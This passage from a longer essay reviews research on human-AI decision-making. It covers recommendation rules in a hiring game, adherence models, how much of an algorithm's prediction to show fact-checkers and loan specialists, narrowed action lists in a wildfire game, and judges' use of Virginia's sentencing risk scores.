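McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task*, predicted before the experiment that Complementary Triage would do best. It came second to the Complementary rule, but the gap was small enough to be chance. They suspect that people perform worse when advice is complicated. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about how their rule worked incorrectly, and that group did not outperform the algorithm alone.

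The game made private information unusually easy to use. Participants knew for certain that engineers were good, whereas a real manager may feel just as sure and be wrong. The designers also knew exactly what the participants knew.

The gain was also modest. The best group made about 1.4 more correct decisions out of 25 than the algorithm would have made alone, and the survey took each person about twelve minutes. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity, as a yes-or-no test, leaves out both the size of the gain and the resources needed to obtain it. A weak judge and a weak algorithm can also pass the test if they do slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint decisions are still poor.

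### Learning from the judge's mistakes

In practice, a designer may have only records from before the judge used the algorithm, which contain no information about how the judge responds to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess propose using a maximin rule here, the one whose worst possible result, given the data and assumptions, is best.

They look at the judge's past mistakes. Suppose a loan officer refuses a group of similar applicants, and a share $q$ of them would have repaid. The designer considers recommending approval. Let the officer follow that advice with probability $a$ when the refusal was right and $\kappa a$ when it was a mistake. With the usual costs, $c_I$ for a needless refusal and $c_{II}$ for a harmful approval, the recommendation gains $q\,\kappa a\,c_I$ from corrected mistakes and loses $(1-q)\,a\,c_{II}$ from new ones. It helps if

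$$q \ge \frac{c_{II}}{\kappa c_I + c_{II}}.$$

With costs of 1 and 4 and a $\kappa$ of 1, the bank should recommend approval only if at least 80 percent of the refused applicants would have repaid. If the officer is four times as likely to follow the advice when mistaken as when right, 50 percent is enough. The same reasoning gives a threshold for recommending refusal, $c_I/(c_I+\kappa c_{II})$, which applies to the share of approved applicants who default. If neither threshold is met, the algorithm makes no recommendation. If both are met, it makes the recommendation with the larger guaranteed gain.

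This "learning from mistakes" rule gives the right answer in the opening example. Suppose both errors are equally bad and the judge's and algorithm's errors are independent. The judge is then wrong in 17 percent of their disagreements in familiar cases and 73 percent in unfamiliar ones. A judge who follows all advice has a $\kappa$ of 1, so the threshold is 50 percent and the algorithm should advise only in unfamiliar cases. Advice in familiar cases would help only if $\kappa$ were above 4.75.

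In the hiring game, McLaughlin and Spiess used only the decisions of the unassisted group. When $\kappa$ is near zero, the rule's only recommendation is to hire applicants of type D, since all of them are good and changing someone's decision about them can only help. Higher values of $\kappa$ produce the Predictive rule and then, from about 4, the Complementary rule. The right value of $\kappa$ can't be determined from the unassisted decisions.

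The method also assumes that the designer knows how every past case would have turned out. A bank lacks those outcomes for the applicants it refused, so it can work out when to recommend refusal but not when to recommend approval. The method further assumes that judges who get no recommendation decide at least as well as they did before, but officers who have grown used to advice might decide worse without it.

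The designer's problem is easier if the judge is perfectly rational. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers an algorithm that chooses which facts in a file to show. If the judge interprets that choice correctly but the designer doesn't know what she knows, the policy that is best for a judge with no private information is also the maximin policy, meaning the one with the best worst-case result. Extra information can only help a rational judge, so having none is the worst case. The judge in the opening example is different because she drops her own better judgment whenever she gets advice.

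### Trying out recommendations at random

A designer who can run experiments doesn't have to guess whether the judge will follow a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest randomly assigning one of several rules to each case, recording the decisions and results, and then picking the recommendation that did best for each kind of case. This intent-to-treat comparison measures what happened after each recommendation, whether or not the judge followed it. For a bank that counts only its own profit, it also avoids the problem of missing outcomes, since a refused applicant brings in nothing whether or not they would have repaid.

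Combining the most successful recommendations into a new rule works only if people respond to a recommendation the same way whichever rule produced it. In the hiring game, choosing the most successful recommendation for each personality type gives the Triage rule. If responses didn't depend on the rule, Triage should have scored at least as well as the others, apart from chance. It scored 2.8 points less than the Complementary rule, with a standard error of about 1.1, which casts doubt on that assumption.

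A likely reason is that "hire" meant different things under the two rules. Triage recommended hiring types D and E, among whom half the sales applicants were bad, while the Complementary rule recommended hiring types B, C and D, among whom all the sales applicants were good. Recommending against type E therefore made the advice about other types more useful. Comparing the rules one type at a time misses this effect. Comparing their average scores captures it and would have picked the Complementary rule, but can only choose among rules that someone has already tried.

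### When the judge follows only some of the advice

In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model compliance more simply. At every step of a plan, the judge follows the advice with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what she has always done. The plan that would be best if she followed it fully may then not be the best one to recommend, though it would be if she always followed either all of a plan or none of it.

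One of their examples fits a doctor and a new drug. Her usual treatment is worth 0.50. The algorithm's plan starts with the new drug and is worth 0.55 if she also takes the recommended second step. But she isn't used to the drug, and her habitual next step after it would bring the value down to -0.45. If she follows each step with probability 0.9, the plan is worth

$$0.81 \times 0.55 + 0.09 \times (-0.45) + 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.455,$$

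which is less than her usual treatment. Unless she follows each step at least 95 percent of the time, the algorithm should recommend what she already does. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence short of perfect, there are problems in which ignoring it does arbitrarily more harm. They also show that a designer who knows only a lower limit for adherence can plan as if the judge were exactly at that limit.

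If the doctor's habitual second step were better than the recommended one, her lapses would help. With different numbers in the same example, following the advice half the time is worth 0.775, more than either plan alone. But a single probability of following the advice can't describe a judge who overrides the algorithm because of something she knows about the case.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode the algorithm 71 percent of the time and reduced overall profitability by 5.8 percent. Their overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage, for which the algorithm had little sales history, but lowered it for products in decline. A designer who knew only the override rate couldn't have distinguished the helpful overrides from the harmful ones. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect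 Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more flexible model of how people respond to advice, in which the probability of each action depends on both the advice and the situation.

Sun and colleagues, also cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, used such differences at Alibaba's warehouses. The algorithm that chose box sizes did not account for some items folding or compressing. The researchers predicted how likely workers were to override each recommendation and changed the recommended box when the likelihood exceeded 50 percent. Overrides fell by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

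### Agreeing with the judge or correcting her

The Complementary rule was often wrong about engineers, but participants still trusted it on other applicants, perhaps because they could see why it was wrong. Without an explanation, visible errors might make the judge lose trust in an algorithm. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a judge who decides for herself when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the advice with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases in which the algorithm agrees with her.

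Suppose the judge from the opening example behaves this way and is confident in the familiar cases. If their errors are independent, an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time agrees with her in 77 percent of those cases. She therefore follows 77 percent of its advice in unfamiliar cases and is right in 85.2 percent of all cases. Suppose the designer then retrains the algorithm on unfamiliar cases, so that it is right in 85 percent of those but only 55 percent of the familiar ones. Although its advice is now better in the cases where she needs help, it agrees with her less often in the familiar ones, so she follows only 54.5 percent of its advice and her overall accuracy falls to 84.3 percent.

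Amin and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a single model generally can't be best at both agreeing with the judge and correcting her. They propose two models, one trained to agree with the judge where she is confident and the other trained to be right where she is unsure. The system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. They tested this on pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds. People alone identified the pictures correctly 65.1 percent of the time. A simulated person was right 69.1 percent of the time with advice from a standard algorithm, 70.9 percent with the best single model, and 75.1 percent with the two models.

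These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers used real people's error patterns and confidence but simulated their response to advice with the same trust model that had motivated the design. The two-model system was also right 82.6 percent of the time on its own, so it would have done better without the person. Once a judge learns that the system tends to echo her when she is confident, its agreement gives her little reason to trust it.

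Making no recommendation in those cases might preserve judges' trust without flattering them. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did get.

### How often do people and algorithms do better together?

The main evidence before these studies was discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.39). In decision tasks, this second gap was 0.27.

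The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the algorithm. They point to work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave participants algorithms of equal accuracy for different tasks:

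| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

An advised person can fall short either by using too little advice or by failing to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the two with a short formula. Let $p_H$ and $p_A$ be the accuracy of the person and the algorithm. When they disagree, the person accepts the advice with probability $H$ if it is right and $F$ if it is wrong. The person's accuracy with advice is then

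$$p_H p_A + p_H(1-p_A)(1-F) + (1-p_H)\,p_A H.$$

If their errors are independent of the algorithm's, people with the hotel reviewers' 55 percent accuracy who accept 90 percent of its right advice lose 3.3 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting the rest. They have to reject at least 22 percent of its wrong advice to make up for this. If they accept right and wrong advice equally often, they can't beat the algorithm, whatever the rate.

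People need practice to learn to tell good advice from bad, and most of the experiments offered little. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were given the correct answers as they went along. When participants got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, the combination did better by 0.30, although the interval runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

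Complementarity doesn't always require feedback, because participants in the hiring game had none and still beat the algorithm. They instead had a full description of the rule and the applicant pool, which few judges will get. Many judges also see only some of the outcomes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor learns whether the machine was right only when she orders a biopsy. Even a rational doctor may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

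## How much of its prediction should the algorithm reveal?

In the hiring game, the Predictive rule showed participants "hire" for both personality type D, where every applicant was good, and type E, where only three in five were. The algorithm could have shown 100 percent and 60 percent instead. For a loan applicant with an 83 percent chance of repaying, the screen could show that number, a category such as "likely to repay", the word "approve", a few facts from the file, or nothing. If the judge has more than two choices, the algorithm can also shorten the list of options.

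The best way to present a prediction depends on what people do with it when they see it, because real people misread numbers, trust themselves too much and get lazy. In theory, showing the full probability should be best. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that an idealised decision-maker who has the calibrated probability needs nothing else from the data behind it. Anyone can turn a probability into a category or an action, but they can't recover the probability from either.

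### One curve for how people respond

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, reduce this problem to one curve. Their judges are fact-checkers who classify statements as true or false. Let $x$ be the calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let $V(x)$ be the chance that a person who sees $x$ classifies the statement correctly. The curve reflects everything that affects the answer, including private information, biases and effort, so the designer doesn't have to measure these separately. Three points from their experiment show its shape:

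| Displayed chance that the statement is true | Person's accuracy, $V(x)$ | Accuracy from simply following the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

Suppose there are 19 statements, 8 with a probability of 0.24 and 11 with a probability of 0.81. People who see these numbers will get about 73% of the first group and 79% of the second right, or about 14.5 of the 19 statements. The designer could instead merge the two groups and show the average, 0.57, for all 19. That number is still calibrated, but people would get only about 12.2 right.

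Merging does harm here because the curve sags below the straight line between the two points. A curve that does this everywhere is convex, which means that for any two probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$ and any weight $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$V\big(w x_1 + (1-w)x_2\big) \le w\,V(x_1) + (1-w)\,V(x_2).$$

Any calibrated display that shows less than the full number merges cases in this way. If $V$ is convex, the designer should therefore merge nothing and show the full probability. (The reasoning is the same as for the prosecutor's test, with the judge's accuracy in place of the prosecutor's payoff.)

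Merging helps where the curve rises above such a line, which can happen if a fairly confident prediction makes people stop checking. Suppose a fact-checker who investigates a statement is right 85 percent of the time, whatever the algorithm predicts, but considers the effort as bad as losing 20 percentage points of accuracy. Investigating is then worth 85 - 20 = 65 to the checker. A checker who sees a prediction of 0.5 will investigate, because 65 is more than 50. One who sees 0.7 will accept the prediction, because 70 is more than 65. Accuracy drops from 85 to 65 percent as the prediction passes 0.65, and returns to 85 percent only when the prediction reaches 0.85.

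The designer does better by hiding a prediction when people would rely on it instead of investigating, even though an investigation would be more accurate. For example, if equal numbers of statements have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and the screen shows 0.5 for all of them, people investigate and accuracy rises from 70 to 85 percent. The designer should still reveal predictions above 0.85 or below 0.15, because they are more accurate than an investigation. The checkers would rather see every prediction, since it saves them work.

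Agarwal and colleagues cite two earlier works on this effect, called effort crowd-out. Athey, Bryan and Gans showed in a 2020 model that partial disclosure can be best because precise predictions discourage people from gathering information. Dell'Acqua found the same problem in a 2022 field experiment with recruiters. More precise predictions reduced their effort by nearly 40 percent, and a less precise AI led to more accurate decisions. Fear of blame was a different reason to hide middling scores. If people instead underreact most to extreme scores, the designer may do best to merge those and reveal the middling ones.

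### Cases that need no judge

If the algorithm displays the number $x$ and classifies the statement by itself, it is right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$. A rational person would do at least as well, because they could always follow the displayed number. The participants who saw 0.81 did slightly worse and were right 79 percent of the time.

When $V(x)$ is below $\max\{x, 1-x\}$, the designer should automate the decision if the rules allow it. This is selective automation, in which the algorithm decides some cases by itself and leaves the rest to a person.

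### When the displayed number isn't enough

All this assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the displayed probability, and not on the wording. People who see 0.57 must do equally well whether every statement behind that number has a 57 percent chance of being true or the number averages some statements at 24 percent and others at 81 percent. Under this assumption, a designer can measure the curve once, under full disclosure, and use it to predict the results of untested displays.

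The assumption fails when the person and the algorithm have overlapping information. In the extreme case, both always arrive at the same estimate. If each statement behind a displayed 0.5 is equally likely to be true or false, the person will be right half the time. If the algorithm displays 0.5 because the designer has merged statements that are certainly true with ones that are certainly false, the person can tell which are true and will always be right. The overlap in the experiment was small, with a correlation between people's unaided assessments and the algorithm's of 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones.

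### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 Americans online and gave each 30 statements from a database of claims based on Wikipedia. About 65 percent of the database's statements were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants entered their own probability on a slider and then saw the right answer. Each correct classification earned 35 cents, and accurate probabilities improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

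Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have achieved by copying GPT-4o. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5, they were right 62 percent of the time, so they had or found information that it lacked. But when the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to follow it. The curve of their accuracy against GPT-4o's probability was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

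Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to choose five policies and predict their accuracy. The trial's registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), includes an amended plan dated August 30, before the second stage began. In September, 2,000 new participants checked eight statements under each policy. In the table, human time is zero for automated statements.

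| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides, no prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 s |
| Person decides, three categories | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 s |
| Person decides, full probability | 73.5% (first-stage result) | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| Confident cases automated, no prediction for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
| Confident cases automated, full probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 s |

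No forecast was off by more than 1.6 percentage points. That is impressive for untested policies, although the errors together are larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.010). One reason is that the second group did slightly worse than the first when shown the same full probabilities. Another is that people who saw no prediction did better than the curve implied, probably because statements that are easy for GPT-4o also tend to be easy for people, which is a mild form of the overlap problem. As a result, showing the full probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points rather than the 6.2 that Agarwal and colleagues had expected.

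For courts and other settings where a person has to decide, the first three rows matter most. Full disclosure clearly beat no advice, and three categories did about as well as the full probability. The categories covered probabilities below 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.68, and above 0.68. The curve is nearly straight within each range, and merging cases along a straight line does not reduce performance.

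Another set of three labels might not work, because the researchers chose the cutoffs to fit the curve and showed participants the average for each range, such as "24 percent", instead of a word or a colour. A court judge in Kentucky who heard "moderate" had to guess what probability that meant.

When automation was allowed, the best policy beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points, so people contributed something. But showing them GPT-4o's prediction for the statements they still had to check added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o was unsure about those statements, so people learned little from its prediction. Hiding the prediction also saved time, partly because the best policy without it automates slightly more cases.

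Asking people for their view first and letting a formula combine it with GPT-4o's prediction wouldn't have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best such formula would be right 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent for the best policy they tested.

### Too much faith in oneself or too little in the algorithm?

Participants could have matched GPT-4o on every confident prediction by copying it. 29 percent of the statements they called certainly false were true, and 16 percent of those they called certainly true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while making people give the algorithm its proper weight would add only 0.1. They hadn't planned this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines their own judgment with the algorithm's prediction in the same way.

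An earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) found the opposite in professional radiologists, who assessed the same cases with and without an AI prediction. They judged their own information about right but gave the AI too little weight. The 2026 version of the fact-checking paper compares the two groups with a simple formula, where $s$ is the person's own estimate and $x$ the algorithm's:

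$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{b}.$$

If the two sources are independent and half of all cases are positive, both exponents should be 1. The fact-checkers had $c = 1.6$ and $b = 0.8$, and the radiologists had $c = 0.87$ and $b = 0.26$. Suppose a person's own estimate is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.2. The correct combined estimate is 0.43, but the formula gives 0.66 for the fact-checkers and 0.64 for the radiologists, so both groups would wrongly override the algorithm. They need different training, because the fact-checkers should learn to give their own estimates less weight, while the radiologists should learn to give the algorithm's more.

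Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks and algorithms.

Exaggerating predictions to offset people's underreaction, as Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou did, may stop helping once people learn what the displayed numbers mean. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of showing 1 for every probability of at least 0.75 and 0 for every probability up to 0.32. If people kept reading the numbers as before, accuracy would be 74.7 percent. Once people have learned what the numbers mean, the predicted accuracy is 73.3 percent, slightly below the 73.5 percent for showing the actual probabilities, because the exaggeration then only hides differences between cases.

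Practice with an algorithm might reduce overconfidence more directly. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people who worked with an AI's original, miscalibrated probabilities made less extreme judgments. There was little evidence that they became better at telling cases apart, so they may mostly have learned to be more cautious in general.

Effort crowd-out was weak in the fact-checking experiment. People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the displayed probability was 1 than when it was 0.5. But the estimated chance that their own information pointed to the right answer fell by only 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points for statements that GPT-4o rated below 0.25. These drops are too small to create a dip in the curve like the one in the example. A designer can't assume that the effect would be as small for recruiters or court judges.

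### A better algorithm needs less help

Because the curve describes people, a designer can combine it with a newer model's predictions without running another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Person decides every case with the full probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
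| Best mix of automation and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but they would hardly improve the result, because on most of those statements they are only slightly better than Sol. Compared with full automation, requiring a person to decide every case raises accuracy by 0.8 points with GPT-4o but lowers it by 3.4 points with Sol.

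No participant saw Sol's predictions, so these figures hold only if people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. Sol's accuracy is also uncertain. Sol could have found the database online, which would inflate its score. But the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand, and in 12 of them the database's label was wrong or ambiguous.

### When two categories beat the full number

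*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) found that loan specialists did better when the algorithm revealed less of its prediction. In the paper's theory, a person who sees the full number will sometimes make a different decision from someone who reads it correctly. The designer can show the same message for those cases and for others where the two would agree, so that the person decides as a correct reader would in both.

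This can correct biases such as correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping information as if it were independent. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and a loan officer reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 0.3. The algorithm uses the same application plus the applicant's credit records, and its estimate is 0.6. The right answer is 0.6, because the algorithm's estimate already accounts for everything the officer saw. An officer who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies the odds (3/7 × 3/2 = 9/14), gets a probability of 0.39 and refuses the loan.

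Now suppose the screen shows only that the score is above 50. If scores are evenly spread, the average score above 50 is 75, which means a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3. The same officer's odds become 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, a probability of 0.56, so the officer approves.

The coarser signal can also cause wrong decisions. Suppose the officer's own estimate is 0.2 and the algorithm's is 0.9. If the officer sees the full number, they arrive at 0.69 and rightly approve, but if they see only "above 50", they arrive at 0.43 and wrongly refuse. Whether merging helps overall depends on how common each kind of case is.

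Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew the officer's own impression of each case, a suitable two-way signal would always beat the full number for an officer who misreads that number. Because the designer rarely knows this impression in practice, they recommend placing the cutoff where the algorithm would switch from refusing to approving. This cutoff gives close to the best two-way signal if small shifts in it hardly change who follows the signal, and if the people who follow it have seen much the same kind of evidence as everyone else. The proof doesn't show that a signal with this cutoff beats the full number, so they ran an experiment.

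The participants were 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each made 50 decisions about real past applications to the lender Home Credit, ten in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct approval or refusal.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Full probability | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
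| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66 percent of the time. In theory, the best cutoff was 50 because the two kinds of error counted equally, and it was the only cutoff that worked. It beat the full probability by 4.0 points, with a standard error of 1.7, or by 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications people saw. Specialists also decided about 7 percent faster with it than with the full probability. At the end, though, 69 of the 149 specialists asked for the full probability, 45 for a two-way signal and 35 for no AI.

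### What separates the two results

The experiments differ most in what the people knew. In the loan experiment, the algorithm had every fact that the specialists had, and their own impressions added nothing to its prediction. Any display that got them to follow the algorithm more often was therefore an improvement. Always following it would have been right 82 percent of the time, so the two-way signal is a second-best solution for lenders that want a person to decide.

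The fact-checkers could look up information that GPT-4o lacked, so they could help with the statements for which its predictions were uncertain. Three categories showed them which statements those were, while a two-way signal would have hidden this. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that if the only goal were to make participants agree with GPT-4o, the best design would be a two-way signal with a cutoff at about 0.52, nearly the same as the one that worked for the loan specialists.

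The amount of overlap between the person's information and the algorithm's also matters. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that a curve like $V$ can't describe their specialists, because the specialists and the algorithm drew on the same application. They cite the radiology experiment as another example of correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues also report that, in that experiment, withholding the AI's prediction improved accuracy in some cases.

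Other differences could have contributed. The loan specialists were professionals and saw a category with its cutoff, while the fact-checkers were members of the public and saw the average probability for each category. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the full probability, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test a two-way signal on their fact-checkers. A bank could find out which situation it is in by looking at past applicants who had the same score. If those whom its officers liked repaid more often than those whom they didn't, the officers know something that the algorithm doesn't, and a two-way signal could waste it. (The bank needs repayment records for both groups, which it may not have.)

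### Selected facts

An algorithm can also withhold its prediction and point the judge to a few facts in the file. The judge can verify those facts and combine them with private information. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* distinguishes two kinds of reader. A naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and assumes the other facts are typical. A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose these facts over others.

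A selection ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones and impractical to compute. The paper therefore recommends designing for naive readers, since sophisticated readers will do at least as well as naive ones with the same selection.

In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same ten facts for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. More facts can make a reader's guess worse because a true fact can mislead. A reader who learns that a house has only one bathroom may guess that it is cheap, which is wrong if the house is expensive for other reasons.

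That result may overstate how well the method works. In the model, the algorithm sees every feature of a case before it chooses what to highlight. If those features include the price, it can pick whichever facts lead the reader to the right answer, but a court's algorithm can't see whether a defendant will reoffend. Also, the readers in the simulation were formulas, so nobody yet knows whether people would do better with ten facts than with 43.

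### Shortened lists

When a judge has many options, the algorithm can remove the bad ones and leave the choice among the rest to the judge. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, with 1,600 people who played 16,000 rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. Each turn, the player chose a burning square on a map. An AI scored every option from 0 to 1, and the system allowed only those whose score, after a small random boost, came within a set margin of the best one. A margin of 0 leaves the player essentially no choice, and a margin of 1 leaves every option open. The researchers developed a search method to find the margin at which people do best.

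Players with the system scored about 30 percent better than players without it and over 2 percent better than the AI alone. This is complementarity, even though the AI was far better than unaided people. Most advice requires people to work out when to trust it, which the overconfident fact-checkers did badly. A shortened list largely removes that problem, because even a player who distrusts the AI can't choose an option it scored very low.

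Limiting the judge to a list of options also removes the judge's power to override the algorithm. A doctor who knows that a patient can't tolerate any of the listed treatments couldn't choose another. The researchers could have let players go outside the list, but the players would again have had to decide when to trust the AI, and the gain might have been smaller.

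## What did court judges do with risk scores?

Court judges can usually reject an algorithm's advice, unlike the players in the wildfire game, who had to choose from the algorithm's list. In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies (drug offences, larceny and fraud) and left judges free to ignore it. According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to use risk assessment in its guidelines to allow alternative sentences for the lowest-risk drug and property offenders.

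### Virginia's cutoff

Virginia's tool gives each defendant points based partly on age bracket but not on race. The guidelines recommend diversion, a sentence without jail or prison, only for defendants whose total falls below a cutoff.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether judges paid attention by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. Albright made the same kind of comparison in Kentucky.

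Stevenson and Doleac also measured the effect on all eligible defendants by comparing them with felony defendants to whom this score didn't apply. They used 64,675 cases from the two years before the tool was introduced and the two years after. If the share of defendants who went to jail or prison had changed equally in both groups, the tool would have had no net effect on incarceration.

### Sentences changed, but reoffending didn't fall

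Judges responded to the score. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just above the cutoff got sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it; the average sentence was 10.7 months. The relationship between predicted risk and sentence length became about a quarter stronger once judges had the tool. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) also reported that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison.

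Judges often rejected the tool's recommendation to divert a defendant. According to a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, the median judge diverted only about 40 percent of the defendants recommended for diversion. The overall diversion rate barely changed when the tool went statewide, from 34 to 33 percent.

The tool's estimated net effects, in percentage points, were:

| Outcome | Change | Standard error |
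|---|---|---|
| Jail or prison sentence | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | +1.6 | 0.6 |
| New felony charge within three years of release | +0.8 | 0.8 |

None of these results is an improvement. The estimate for convictions after sentencing is precise enough that a fall of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. Convictions after release rose by more than chance would easily explain, but new charges did not clearly rise, so this is weak evidence that the tool made things worse.

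Reoffending did not fall, even though judges moved jail and prison time from low-risk defendants to high-risk ones. The 2019 version found no sign that this was because prison made the high-risk defendants more likely to reoffend. Among defendants near the cutoff, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

Weak prediction is a better explanation. Stevenson and Doleac measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that someone who reoffends has a higher score than someone who doesn't. A coin flip would give 0.5, and Virginia's tool scored 0.579. They built a more complex model with more facts about each defendant, including race, and it reached only 0.591, so a better formula would have helped little with the data available. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review in which tools for bail decisions did somewhat better, with AUCs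 from 0.64 to 0.73. Virginia's tool has a harder task because it covers only people with similar, low-level offences.

When predictions are weak, changing who goes to prison prevents little reoffending. Jailing someone with a 20 percent risk of reoffending instead of someone with a 15 percent risk prevents about one reoffence for every twenty swaps, even if prison stops all offending.

### Leniency towards the young

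Judges also held back from using age, one of the tool's best predictors. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher risk scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found that among defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, those under 23 got sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants did.

A judge can read defendants' risks correctly and still divert a riskier defendant while imprisoning a less risky one, if she has goals other than preventing reoffending. A researcher who looks only at reoffending would call this a mistake. Suppose a judge usually considers a harmful release four times as bad as a needless prison term, so she imprisons defendants with a risk above 20 percent. If she considers prison twice as damaging for a 20-year-old, her threshold for him rises to a third. She will then divert a 20-year-old with a 30 percent risk and imprison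 a 45-year-old with a 25 percent risk.

The judge may also think that the younger man deserves less punishment, whether or not he reoffends. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they seem less to blame for what they do. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers at bail hearings too, even though bail is supposed to prevent harm, not to punish.

Most of the judges' leniency toward young defendants remained after they were given risk scores, which suggests that it was a deliberate choice and not just ignorance that youth predicts reoffending. The scores may have corrected some misjudgments, since young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Some of the remaining leniency may have come from prosecutors, who influence sentences through plea bargains.

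If judges had followed every recommendation, the relative rise for defendants under 23 would have been between 8 and 16 points, depending on what sentences researchers assume judges would have given. The range is wide because a recommendation to divert some defendants doesn't determine the sentences for those who get no such recommendation, or for low-risk defendants whose offences would normally lead to prison. Estimates of total incarceration vary for the same reason. It falls by 7 to 19 points in three of Stevenson and Doleac's four alternative simulations and rises by 5 in the fourth. Overall, they conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration but harsher sentences for the young.

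### The same pattern by race

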